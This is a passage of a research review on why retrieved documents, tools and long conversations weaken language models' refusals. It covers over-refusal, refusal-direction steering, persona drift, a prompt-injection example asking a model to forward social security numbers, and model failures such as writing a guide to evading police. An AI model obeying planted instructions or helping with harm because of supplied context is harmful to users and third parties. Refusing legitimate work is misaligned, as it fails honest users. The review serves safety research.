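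Moore and colleagues also tested length directly by giving GPT-5.4 more of the original conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Across broader categories of behavior, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about the same amount, even after the researchers accounted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behavior. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or actively helping with harm.

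This is better evidence about length than any case record, because the model and the user's latest message stayed the same. But the added messages came from the same troubled conversation. Fu and colleagues found that unrelated book text had little effect on how most models handled plainly stated harmful requests, so the content of the extra messages may matter more than their number. Also, other models, mostly GPT-4o, had written the earlier replies, and the conversations might never have reached that point if GPT-5.4 had been answering from the start.

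## Explanations of the change and how far they have been tested

Researchers have offered at least six explanations for why supplied text can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Several could be true at once. Most come from the discussion sections of papers that measured the change without testing its cause.

1. Training gap: safety training mostly used short, direct requests, so a model may not refuse the same request when other text surrounds it.
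2. Task shift: an instruction to summarize or answer from sources turns the request into a writing job, and the model stops judging whether it should help.
3. Recall: text on the same topic leads the model to state harmful information it already had.
4. Dilution: the harmful request becomes a small part of a long input and has less influence on the answer.
5. Character drift: the model moves away from the helpful, harmless assistant that its developers trained it to play.
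6. Better reading: a more capable model extracts more from whatever it receives, including harmful content.

The table shows roughly how the rate of harmful answers would change, compared with no documents, if each explanation were correct. The last row gives the actual results from Indira Saravanan and Fraser.

| Explanation | Random text | On-topic text | Text with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
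| Training gap | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Task shift | Rise, if the model still tries to answer | Rise | Rise |
| Recall | No change | Rise | Rise |
| Dilution | Rise with length | Rise with length | Smaller rise, since the text adds harmful content |
| Character drift | Little change if the text is factual | Little change if the text is factual | Little change if the text is factual |
| Better reading | No change | No change | Rise, largest in the best readers |
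| Result in five models | Lowest rate in all five | Clear rise in one | Highest rate in all five |

Of the explanations, better reading fits the pattern best. Recall has some support from Qwen-2.5-7B, the one model that got worse with on-topic text. But the random articles gave the models an easy reason to stop, so the low rates with those articles don't rule out a training gap, a task shift or dilution.

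### Evidence from the models' answers

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also tested the better-reading explanation more directly. Across five models, scores for answering harmless and harmful questions from a document had a correlation of −0.70. They had expected the models that were best at one to be best at the other. With only five models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that better readers are safer. But reading ability clearly isn't the only thing that matters, since Phi-4 was the best reader and answered the fewest harmful questions correctly. Very poor reading can still make a model look safe, as it did for Gemma-7B in An and colleagues' study.

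The best evidence for a training gap is Huang and colleagues' training experiment, in which long safety examples helped more than the same questions and answers without the long text. But this explanation doesn't predict what a model will do with unfamiliar input. The model could just as well refuse too much, as Llama-3.1-8B did when Maskey and colleagues gave it harmful passages with harmless questions. A training gap may explain why refusal becomes unreliable, but not why the model then helps.

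An and colleagues suggest that retrieval changes the model's task. Relevant passages may make a topic look safe to discuss, and combining sources is unlike the tasks in safety training. In their account, once the model starts to answer, it answers as helpfully as it can and adds information from its training.

Yu and colleagues divide this idea into two hypotheses. In "task framing shift", the retrieved content leads the model to treat its task as combining information rather than judging safety. In "instructional interference", the agent's instructions to retrieve and answer outweigh its safety instructions. The difference matters to developers because they can rewrite instructions much more easily than they can change search results.

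The change could come from the instructions or the content, and there is evidence for both. Chen and colleagues' research agent complied about as often without retrieval as with it, which suggests that the instructions were responsible. Nawal and colleagues' results depended on whether the page was relevant, which suggests that the content was.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of instructions in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open-weight models the same harmful requests as plain chat and with tools available, such as one for making wire transfers, and counted how often a request that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Replacing a neutral system message with one that encouraged tool use raised this rate from 25% to 49% for Mistral-7B and from 8% to 18% for Command-R-7B, but the rate fell somewhat for the other three models. Instructions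 to act can therefore weaken refusal in some models, but this isn't a general explanation.

The simplest way to test the effect of the instruction is to place the documents before the question without saying how to use them. Neither An and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tried this. Until someone does, task shift remains a plausible guess about why RAG changes safety behavior.

Models clearly do recall harmful information, since the guide to escaping the police and Qwen's answer about a chemical agent both contained material that the documents lacked. But recall explains what a model writes once it has started to help, not why it started. On-topic text might trigger the recall, or it might make the request look legitimate. The answers would look much the same either way, so it is still a guess that the text triggers the recall.

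### Directions in activation space

Researchers can also look for causes inside a model. At each token and each layer, the model's state is a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction in activation space is a pattern of change across those numbers, and some directions correspond to recognizable behaviors.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives a standard formula for finding a refusal direction:

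r = (average h over refused prompts) − (average h over other prompts)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer and one position in the prompt. Suppose h had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for refused prompts and (1, −1) for the others. The difference is r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1:

r̂ = (0.6, 0.8)

We measure how strongly a new prompt activates this direction by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. A harmful question with activations (4, 2) has a refusal signal of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. If added text changes the activations to (3, −1), the signal falls to 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.

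A fall like this is only correlated with the model helping. To test whether it is a cause, researchers can add 3 × r̂ to the new activations, which gives (4.8, 1.4) and brings the signal back to 4. If the model refuses again, the lost signal mattered. But the activations still differ from the original (4, 2), so if the model doesn't refuse, the remaining difference may be the cause.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends strongly on one such direction. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

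Later work has complicated the result. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found several independent refusal directions. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, and found that refusal depended on both the activations and the written reasoning. When the researchers changed the activations but kept the original reasoning, the reasoning partly counteracted the change. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also adds and removes directions, but treats this as a test of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal works through it.

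### The refusal signal when the context changes

An and colleagues called for studies of models' internal workings to explain why safe documents can lead to unsafe answers. The closest evidence comes from contexts with tools, other questions or earlier conversation instead of retrieved documents.

Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of their five models and measured it with and without tools. The table shows four of their results. "Weaker signal" is the percentage of random pairs of one unsafe and one safe case in which the unsafe case had the weaker refusal signal, so 50% would be chance.

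| Model | Signal with tools | Weaker signal in the unsafe case | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal | Refusals in chat, before and after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Fell | 81% | 24% | 78% → 94% |
| Mistral-7B | Fell | 76% | 20% | 49% → 33% |
| Command-R-7B | Fell | 77% | 34% | 68% → 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Fell | 79% | 90% | 66% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No clear change | 86% | 13% | 71% → 59% |

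The signal predicted unsafe calls in every model, but in four of the five, restoring it to the level it had without tools prevented fewer than half of them. A signal can predict unsafe calls without causing them. In Llama, it predicted them best, yet tools hardly changed it and restoring it had the least effect. Some requests may look less harmful than others, which would both weaken the signal and make the model more likely to act.

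Gemma may not be a real exception, because only about 13% of its responses were unsafe to begin with, and restoring the signal worked almost entirely by stopping it from calling any tool. Across the five models, 80% to 96% of the remaining tool calls were unsafe. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model calls a tool than on whether the call is safe.

These results may understate the role of refusal. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often, when it should have made them refuse less. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves ordinary answers largely unchanged. The researchers may therefore have restored the wrong signal, or only part of the right one. The prompts with tools were also worded differently, so the tools may not have caused the whole fall.

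Some evidence from inside the model also supports dilution. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that the refusal signal weakened as harmless questions were added to a prompt, although the model still detected the harmful question where it appeared. This suggests that a model can detect harm but lose that signal before it starts to answer. However, the added questions also gave the model more to answer, so a shift in the task could have contributed. Dilution must also account for Fu and colleagues' finding that models rarely fulfilled a plainly harmful request placed within 64,000 tokens of book text.

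*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examines the effect of an earlier turn of questioning in the conversation. In 13 selected cases, an intervention that included a push along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11, compared with 1 when the push was equally large but in a random direction. This is good causal evidence that the refusal signal mattered in those cases, but they were few and not randomly sampled. The questioning weakened the refusal signal in 99 of 105 additional samples, so the weakening itself seems common.

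### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied character drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and had each character answer 240 questions under five different prompts. They averaged the activations for each character, keeping only responses in which the model had taken on the role, and did the same for the model's ordinary responses. The axis is the difference:

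Assistant Axis = (average for ordinary responses) − (average across characters)

A high value means the model is behaving as its usual assistant character. The evaluator and consultant roles are near that end, and the ghost and bard roles are near the other.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed in the assistant range when helping with code or writing but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature caused the most drift, while practical questions kept the model in its usual role.

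The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so drift didn't simply build up with length. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. But the latest message depends on the earlier conversation, so the history may still matter indirectly.

To see whether drift leads to harm, the researchers asked models to play a character and answer an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. Models that had moved further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two characters were about equally far from the assistant.

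### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tested the axis causally, with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, h·v is the model's current position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 3, the formula moves a model at 1 up to 3 and leaves a model at 4 unchanged. The researchers applied the formula at several layers of Qwen and Llama, setting τ near the typical value for ordinary responses.

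Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The harmful requests came with instructions to play a character who would comply, and capping should work best on prompts of this kind. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

They also replayed several conversations with the same user messages. In one, Llama had encouraged a simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognized the user's distress and suggested connecting with other people.

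In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), pushing a model towards the assistant end cut harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9% across nine languages. A somewhat weaker push the other way raised it only to 57.7%. Moving towards the assistant end evidently makes a model safer, but this doesn't show that the model's original failures came from drift away from that end, because a treatment can work without reversing the original cause.

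### Drift in coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found a different kind of drift in ordinary work. They put a long, real coding session into the contexts of 23 models, then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner. For 17 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the coding session than after meaningless filler of the same length, so length alone can't explain the change. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, and the change usually appeared early instead of growing steadily.

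The size of this effect is uncertain. In a larger test of Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.17, but judges from five model families disagreed even about the direction of the change. Newer models also varied widely, with a drop of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. A model's stated liking for Python is also not evidence that it has become more willing to help with a crime.

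Ding and colleagues also shifted Qwen 3 32B's internal state back along Lu and colleagues' axis after the model had read part of a coding session. Its position on the axis recovered, but the average score of its answers fell by 0.24. The axis therefore doesn't capture every change in a model's manner, at least at the layer and strengths they tried.

Character drift is a reasonable explanation for some failures in long emotional conversations, where Lu and colleagues observed it and reduced harm by limiting it. Their users were simulated, so it is still uncertain how much drift contributed to cases like Allan Brooks's. Drift is much less likely to explain failures with RAG, because answering a question from encyclopedia passages resembles the practical tasks that kept models in their usual role. Measuring the axis with and without retrieved documents would test this.

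## Being faithful to a source and refusing to help with harm

A company that builds an assistant on its own documents usually wants answers that stay close to those documents and make full use of them. Safety training, however, teaches the assistant's underlying model to withhold some content. These aims rarely conflict when the documents cover harmless topics such as saving money or washing windows, but they can when someone with a good reason to read about a crime asks for a summary of a document that describes how it was committed.

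### How a grounding benchmark scores an answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as grounded when the supplied text supports every claim that needs support. Each of the benchmark's 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a task such as answering a question or writing a summary, and an instruction to rely only on the document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law.

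Three judge models check whether each answer addresses the request and whether the document supports its claims. The score for one answer works out as:

score = e × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃) / 3

Each g is 1 if that judge finds every claim supported, and 0 otherwise. The value of e is 0 if all three judges decide the answer doesn't address the request, and 1 otherwise. An answer that addresses the request therefore scores 0.67 if two of the three judges find every claim supported.

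Jacovi and colleagues have no separate rule for refusals on safety grounds, but their formula suggests that a justified refusal would probably score the same as an invented answer. "I can't help with that" makes no factual claim, so each g should be 1, but it ignores the request, so e will probably be 0. The refusal would get full marks if even one judge decided that it did address the request. That could happen, since each judge matched the reference labels for this step only 67% to 70% of the time, although a flat refusal should be easier to spot than a vague answer.

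This is reasonable for a benchmark made of ordinary work requests, where a refusal is nearly always a failure. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a later paper, describes a second version (2025) with the same prompts and updated judges, so that version doesn't test when a model should refuse either. But if a developer used such a score as the only reward in training, the model would have almost no incentive to refuse anything.

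Safety training conflicts less with sticking to a source than with using it fully, because an answer can be grounded without being complete. A summary that leaves out the most dangerous details of a document, and makes no false claims about the rest, is still fully grounded. Under the FACTS rules, it loses points only if it leaves out so much that all three judges mark it as failing the request. Jacovi and colleagues give one example of such a failure, in which an answer about why a company's revenue fell says only that the company "faced challenges".

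### Do grounded models refuse less?

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, reward only one for grounded answers, and compare how often each refuses harmful requests. Zhan and colleagues came fairly close with their search training, but they rewarded correct answers rather than grounded ones. Harmful answers rose with one training algorithm and fell with another.

Comparing existing models gives weaker evidence. In one of An and colleagues' tests, models had to answer from irrelevant passages alone, so a model that gave few correct answers was keeping to its documents. The table combines some of their results with FACTS scores for the two models that both studies tested.

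| Model | FACTS score | Correct answers with irrelevant passages | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, harmless passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | not tested | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | not tested | 21.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o have nearly the same FACTS score, and both kept to their documents in An and colleagues' test. Yet harmless passages raised GPT-4o's unsafe rate by 7.8 points and Claude's by only 0.4. Llama-2-70B often answered from memory against instructions, but its unsafe rate rose by 2.2 points. Across all eleven models, the correlation between answering from memory and the rise in unsafe answers is about 0.2, which could easily be due to chance.

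The comparison shows that a model can keep closely to its documents and still refuse harmful requests. These models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from it what training for faithfulness does.

### A fraud report

Suppose a compliance officer gives an assistant an internal report on a fraud and asks for a one-page summary for the company's board. An employee had set up a fake supplier, sent invoices just below the amount that needed a manager's approval, and approved them personally.

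A good summary has to include the employee's method. If it says only that the employee exploited weaknesses in the payment process, it is as uninformative as the answer about falling revenue, and the board can't tell what to fix. The officer already has the report, so the summary adds little they could misuse.

The officer then asks for "a plan based on this report." The officer most likely wants a plan to prevent another fraud, but the request could mean other things.

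| Request | What the report supplies | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the report | All of the facts | Selection and wording |
| Plan how to prevent a repeat | The weaknesses | New controls, such as a second approver |
| Plan a test of the new controls | The method | Test cases and a sequence of steps |
| Plan the same fraud at another company | The method | Changes to fit the target and avoid detection |

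A strict rule to use only the document works badly for the three plans because the model adds more to each of them than to the summary. For example, the report may not mention a second approver. A judge could treat a recommendation to add one as an opinion, which needs no support, or as an unsupported claim. A model that follows the rule very strictly would write mostly about the fraud itself, which matters least in a prevention plan.

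The request to test the controls is the hardest of these to judge. The company may need to know whether its software would catch a fake supplier, but a realistic test resembles the fraud. A sensible reply could suggest test invoices that a senior manager knows about in advance, without advising on how to hide the payments. If the officer asks how to keep the test hidden from everyone, including the auditors, the model has a reason to ask why.

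### OpenAI's rules for supplied text

OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, ranks instructions in this order:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override
2. System rules and messages from OpenAI
3. The developer's instructions
4. The user's instructions
5. Guidelines, which context can override

Quoted text, attached files and tool results rank below all of these and have no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions they contain as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for an email about it. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the email, point out the odd line, and ask whether the user meant it.

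A user or developer can give supplied text some authority. For example, when a programmer asks for a new feature, the model should normally follow the contributor instructions that come with the code. OpenAI tells models to consider where such text came from and how much the user is likely to know about it. A file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than one in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

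OpenAI bars models from producing "restricted content", which includes sensitive personal data and detailed, actionable steps for illegal activities. The rule applies even when the purpose is informational or historical, but models may transform restricted content that the user supplied, which presumably includes summarizing or translating it. Sexual content involving minors is banned even when the user supplied it.

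These rules allow the officer's summary because the report may not be detailed enough to count as restricted, and if it is, the officer supplied it. For the prevention plan, the closest example is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should list common methods without detailed instructions, even though it should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI accepts that someone could misuse the list, but attributes that misuse to the person rather than the model. The rules clearly prohibit a plan to repeat the fraud elsewhere, because the new steps go beyond transforming the report.

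The exception is less clear in a RAG system. If the officer asks a general question and the company's software finds the report in an archive, it is uncertain whether the user supplied it. OpenAI sometimes uses "user" as shorthand for both users and developers, so a developer's document collection might qualify. A web page that the model found is harder to describe as user-supplied. The distinction matters because someone who pastes in a document already has it, while someone who receives search results may be seeing the material for the first time.

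OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. New guidance on context tells models to adapt to what they know about a user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request. According to Newsroom America, minimizing harm now means accounting for the foreseeable effects of a model's actions as well as respecting firm safety boundaries. By that standard, a plan for fraud is worse than a summary, even when both draw on the same report.

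Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases because several considerations already settle their answers. The test of the company's controls would be a more useful example, because its aim is good but the details could still help someone commit fraud.

Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A character-based approach leaves more to the model's judgment. But the difference is one of degree, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

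### Whose commands count, and which facts a model may repeat

Researchers call this kind of ranking an instruction hierarchy. It is a sensible defense against hidden commands in web pages, which could lead a model to obey someone who has no right to direct it. It also covers the model's own earlier messages, which have no authority in OpenAI's ranking and should not influence how the model interprets higher-level rules. If models followed the ranking reliably, a history of bad replies would affect them less.

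But the hierarchy determines only which instructions a model should follow. If the fraud report contained a line telling AI systems to approve a payment, the model should ignore it. Even without that line, the model still has to decide how much of the method to describe. The hierarchy doesn't determine this, because the officer is a legitimate user making a permitted request, so the model has to rely on the rules on content.

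The same limit applies to the safety losses that An and colleagues measured. When Llama-3-8B wrote its guide to evading the police, the harmful instruction came from the user, and the Wikipedia passages supplied only facts. A model could give those passages no authority and still write the guide. The system message that stopped Gemini from copying bad advice described the supplied text as untrusted evidence, but even that message gives a model no rule about which facts to pass on.

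### When refusal blocks legitimate work

Auditors, lawyers, content moderators and police officers read harmful documents as part of their jobs. An assistant that refuses whenever a document describes wrongdoing can't help them with this work. Maskey and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that this is a risk for some models.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. GPT-4o refused 4.5% of An and colleagues' harmless questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.8%, probably because the models failed to find the answer. A count of refusals on legitimate documents will also include these cases.

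A simple calculation shows how a strong penalty for harm leads to too much refusal. Let g be the average reward for answering, p the probability that the user means harm, and c the penalty for helping someone who does. If refusing earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when:

g > p × c, or p < g / c

If g is 0.8 and c is 8, the model should refuse whenever p is above 10%. It will therefore refuse a request about fraud that has a 15% chance of coming from someone who means harm. In 100 such requests, it will turn away 85 honest users to stop 15 dishonest ones. Refusing that many honest users could be right when the request is about a weapon, but wrong when it is about an expenses scam. Models don't do this calculation when they answer, but training with such a reward would push them towards the same result.

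The penalty c should also depend on how much the answer helps a dishonest user. If a summary tells that user almost nothing new, c might be 2 instead of 8, and the model should answer unless the chance of bad intent is above 40%.

### Does repeating a document add to the harm?

People who think models should repeat supplied material argue that c is close to zero because the user already has the text. In their view, refusing to summarize it withholds nothing and deprives honest users of a useful tool. OpenAI's exception for user-supplied content seems to rest on similar reasoning. OpenAI also considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that someone could misuse.

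The argument is strong for a short document that the user has read and understood. It is weaker for a long or highly technical one, because finding the few important passages takes time and skill. Jacovi and colleagues' annotators had to write non-trivial requests that called for processing long documents, and the benchmark is useful because processing them is valuable. This is also valuable to a dishonest user, because a fully grounded summary can save days of reading even if it contains no new facts.

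People who think selecting and synthesizing information adds real help can also cite Llama-3-8B's guide to evading the police. The guide was harmful because the model put a fact from its source to a new use and added material of its own, so it did more than repeat its documents.

The argument for repetition also assumes that the user already had the document. With retrieval, the system may have found something the user didn't know about, and the search itself can help the user. Public material isn't always acceptable to repeat, either. For example, OpenAI tells models not to give out a private person's phone number, even if it is online.

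The answer also depends on the kind of harm. An and colleagues seem right that a legal answer drawn from a statute may not be a violation when the question is what the statute says. Much of the danger in legal advice from a model is that it could be wrong, and a reliable source makes mistakes less likely. But applying the statute to someone's own case still takes judgment that the text doesn't supply.

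Faithfulness to a source can make legal, medical and financial answers safer, but it can make other answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, more harmful. A mistake might make the instructions fail, so an answer that closely follows a reliable source is more dangerous than one the model makes up. A single rule about repeating documents will therefore be wrong for one group or the other.

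The officer's requests divide in a similar way. The model should summarize the report in full, because the officer already has it and an accurate summary helps the board. The plans need more care because the model contributes its own ideas, and how much those would help a fraudster depends on what the officer wants each plan to do.

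## Testing a whole system, and the automated judges it depends on

Before the compliance officer's company releases its assistant, it needs to know how often the assistant will give harmful answers. It can't learn this from a safety score for the underlying model, because the product adds documents, instructions, filters and perhaps stored memory. Testing the whole product produces far more answers than people can read, so a model judges them, and the result also depends on that model.

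### Why the bare model's score doesn't carry over

A product's rate of harmful answers to a question is an average over the contexts it might build around that question:

P(harmful) = Σ P(c) × P(harmful | c)

Here c is one such context, for example the question with five particular passages, and P(c) is how often the product builds it. A bare-model test measures the rate for the question alone. A RAG product never sends the question alone, so the bare-model score isn't a term in the sum. That score is only a rough guide, and a poor one for choosing among the safest models, as the three that tied at 0.3% in An and colleagues' study showed.

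The retriever largely determines P(c), so a weak one can make a system look safe. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, Qwen-2.5-7B correctly answered 82.9% of harmful questions with the article that contained the answer and 17.3% with on-topic articles. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that the retriever DPR ranked the matching harmful passage first for 16% of requests, while the best of its rivals did so for 61%. Suppose Qwen received only the top result from each, and every other result was merely on topic:

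With DPR: 0.16 × 82.9% + 0.84 × 17.3% ≈ 28%

With the best retriever: 0.61 × 82.9% + 0.39 × 17.3% ≈ 57%

The two studies used different collections, so this is only an illustration. But a company could double its rate of harmful answers by improving its search, without changing the model or the documents.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested without a retriever, which isolates the model's behavior but, as they acknowledge, leaves out how ranking and rewritten queries affect the result. A company needs to test with fixed documents to learn what the model does with them, and with its own retriever to learn how often the model will receive them.

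### What a full test has to vary

| What to vary | Versions to compare | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Documents with the answer, on the topic, and on other subjects | Crediting the model with caution when the collection lacks the answer |
| Retriever | The current one and a stronger one | Approving a system whose search is too weak to find the harmful document |
| Instruction | The product's own wording and a neutral one | Blaming the documents for an effect of the prompt |
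| Length | Short, medium and near the model's limit, with harmless requests at each length | Counting confusion as refusal |
| Position | Harmful text at the start, middle and end | Missing a failure that occurs in only one order |
| Memory | An empty store and a realistic one | Missing a failure that affects only long-standing users |

The number of answers needed to test every combination grows quickly. Three collections, two retrievers, two instructions, three lengths, three positions and two states of memory make 216 set-ups. Running the 346 questions in RAG-Safety-Bench on each set-up produces 74,736 answers. Changing one thing at a time from the product's normal set-up requires only ten set-ups and 3,460 answers.

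Testing one change at a time misses effects that need two changes at once. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, documents containing bad advice had almost no effect without an added instruction to continue in the same style. A reasonable compromise is to test each change separately and then test the combinations that users will often meet, such as a long conversation with both memory and search turned on.

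Attack tests also need to be run on the full system, because adversarial prompts that An and colleagues tuned on a model without retrieval mostly failed once retrieval was on.

Providers' terms of service can keep outsiders from running such tests on commercial models, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser ask researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

### Refusing on principle and lacking the answer

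Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had a model classify each response by whether it was a refusal and, if so, why. Its labels matched human annotators' 85% of the time. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic articles, and even more common with random ones.

If a model refuses only because the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, the refusal stops protecting anyone once the company adds the missing document or improves its search. The model's stated reason is weak evidence of why it refused, since a model that would have refused anyway might still say that the documents don't cover the question. A better test is to supply the answer and see whether the model still refuses, because missing information can't then be the reason.

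Counting refusals can also make a model look less safe than it is. When the researchers asked about intercepting network traffic, Phi-4 warned that doing so without authorization is illegal and then explained how to protect a network. Many other responses were also neither refusals nor harmful. A useful test therefore distinguishes at least between refusing for safety reasons, lacking the answer, giving safe help, and giving harmful help.

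### What the laboratories report

Some developers test their products as well as their models. In its standard tests, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. When Anthropic tested the model on its chat service, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how it handled harmful requests. Testing a model without its product's system prompt can therefore understate the product's safety as well as overstate it.

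In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports more responsible behavior in browsing and workplace settings. But its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anthropic lists long context and agentic search among its tests of Claude Opus 5's abilities. Such tests measure how well a model uses what it reads, not whether it should help.

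### How far the judges agree

The table shows the share of responses that each of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's three safety classifiers flagged as unsafe, averaged over all models and conditions.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
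| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates are fairly close, but ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud. It applied four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of them obviously covers fraud. A company that used it as the only judge of a financial assistant would find almost nothing wrong. Taking the majority verdict of three judges only partly solves this, because when one judge rarely flags a subject, the other two usually both have to flag a response for it to count. For fraud, the majority flagged 13.0% of responses, fewer than either Llama Guard or WildGuard alone.

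Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged at random at its own rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of responses and WildGuard flagged 19.6%, so by chance both would flag 2.8% and both would pass 69.1%, making pₑ about 72%. Their kappa was 0.66, which implies they agreed on about 90% of responses. ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48, usually described as moderate agreement.

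Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters most when unsafe answers are rare. An and colleagues' two judges agreed on 85% of answers. If each had flagged 10% of the answers as unsafe, they would have agreed on 82% by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.17.

Disagreement between automated judges affects the size of the results more than their direction. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the main trends were generally the same whichever judge they used.

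### Risks that a general-purpose filter doesn't cover

The right definition of an unsafe answer depends on the business. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out 14 categories of risk for investment firms, brokers and the companies that supply their software. Violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm, which take up much of a typical safety benchmark, mostly fall into a single category called "social media headline risk". Other categories include disclosing confidential information, recommending whether to buy a stock, suggesting ways to manipulate a market, and straying off topic. Some general standards accept financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer, but a regulated broker may have to meet stricter rules.

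Researchers at Bloomberg tested existing safety filters on data from four exercises in which people tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. The systems based their answers on retrieved material such as news and company filings. Human annotators labeled 772 of the 7,340 answers (10.5%) unsafe.

Llama Guard 3 caught 12% of the unsafe answers, and fewer than half of its flags were correct. Adding descriptions of the financial categories to its prompt raised its catch rate only to 13%. The same change raised ShieldGemma's catch rate from 2% to 25%, but ShieldGemma then flagged 32.8% of a separate set of ordinary business questions.

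These errors would have badly distorted an automated safety score. Based on the reported figures, Llama Guard 3 with its usual prompt would give an unsafe rate of about 2.7%, and ShieldGemma with the longer prompt would give about 14.6%. ShieldGemma's rate is closer to the annotators' 10.5%, but 82% of its flags were wrong, so its false alarms roughly offset the unsafe answers it missed. A nearly correct overall rate therefore doesn't show that a judge can identify which answers need fixing.

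The test is hard on these filters because their makers hadn't trained them to catch financial misconduct. But they also did poorly on headline risk, which they should cover. The F1 score combines how much harm a filter catches with how often its flags are right. Three of the filters scored 0.34 to 0.58 on headline risk, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on their makers' own tests.

False alarms matter even at low rates. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of queries when only 0.01% are malicious. Even if it catches them all, it blocks about 100 legitimate queries for every malicious one it catches.

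### When a filter reads the documents too

In an ordinary RAG product, a filter can check the user's question and the model's answer without receiving the retrieved documents. If the software passes the filter the full prompt, which includes those documents, its verdicts may change.

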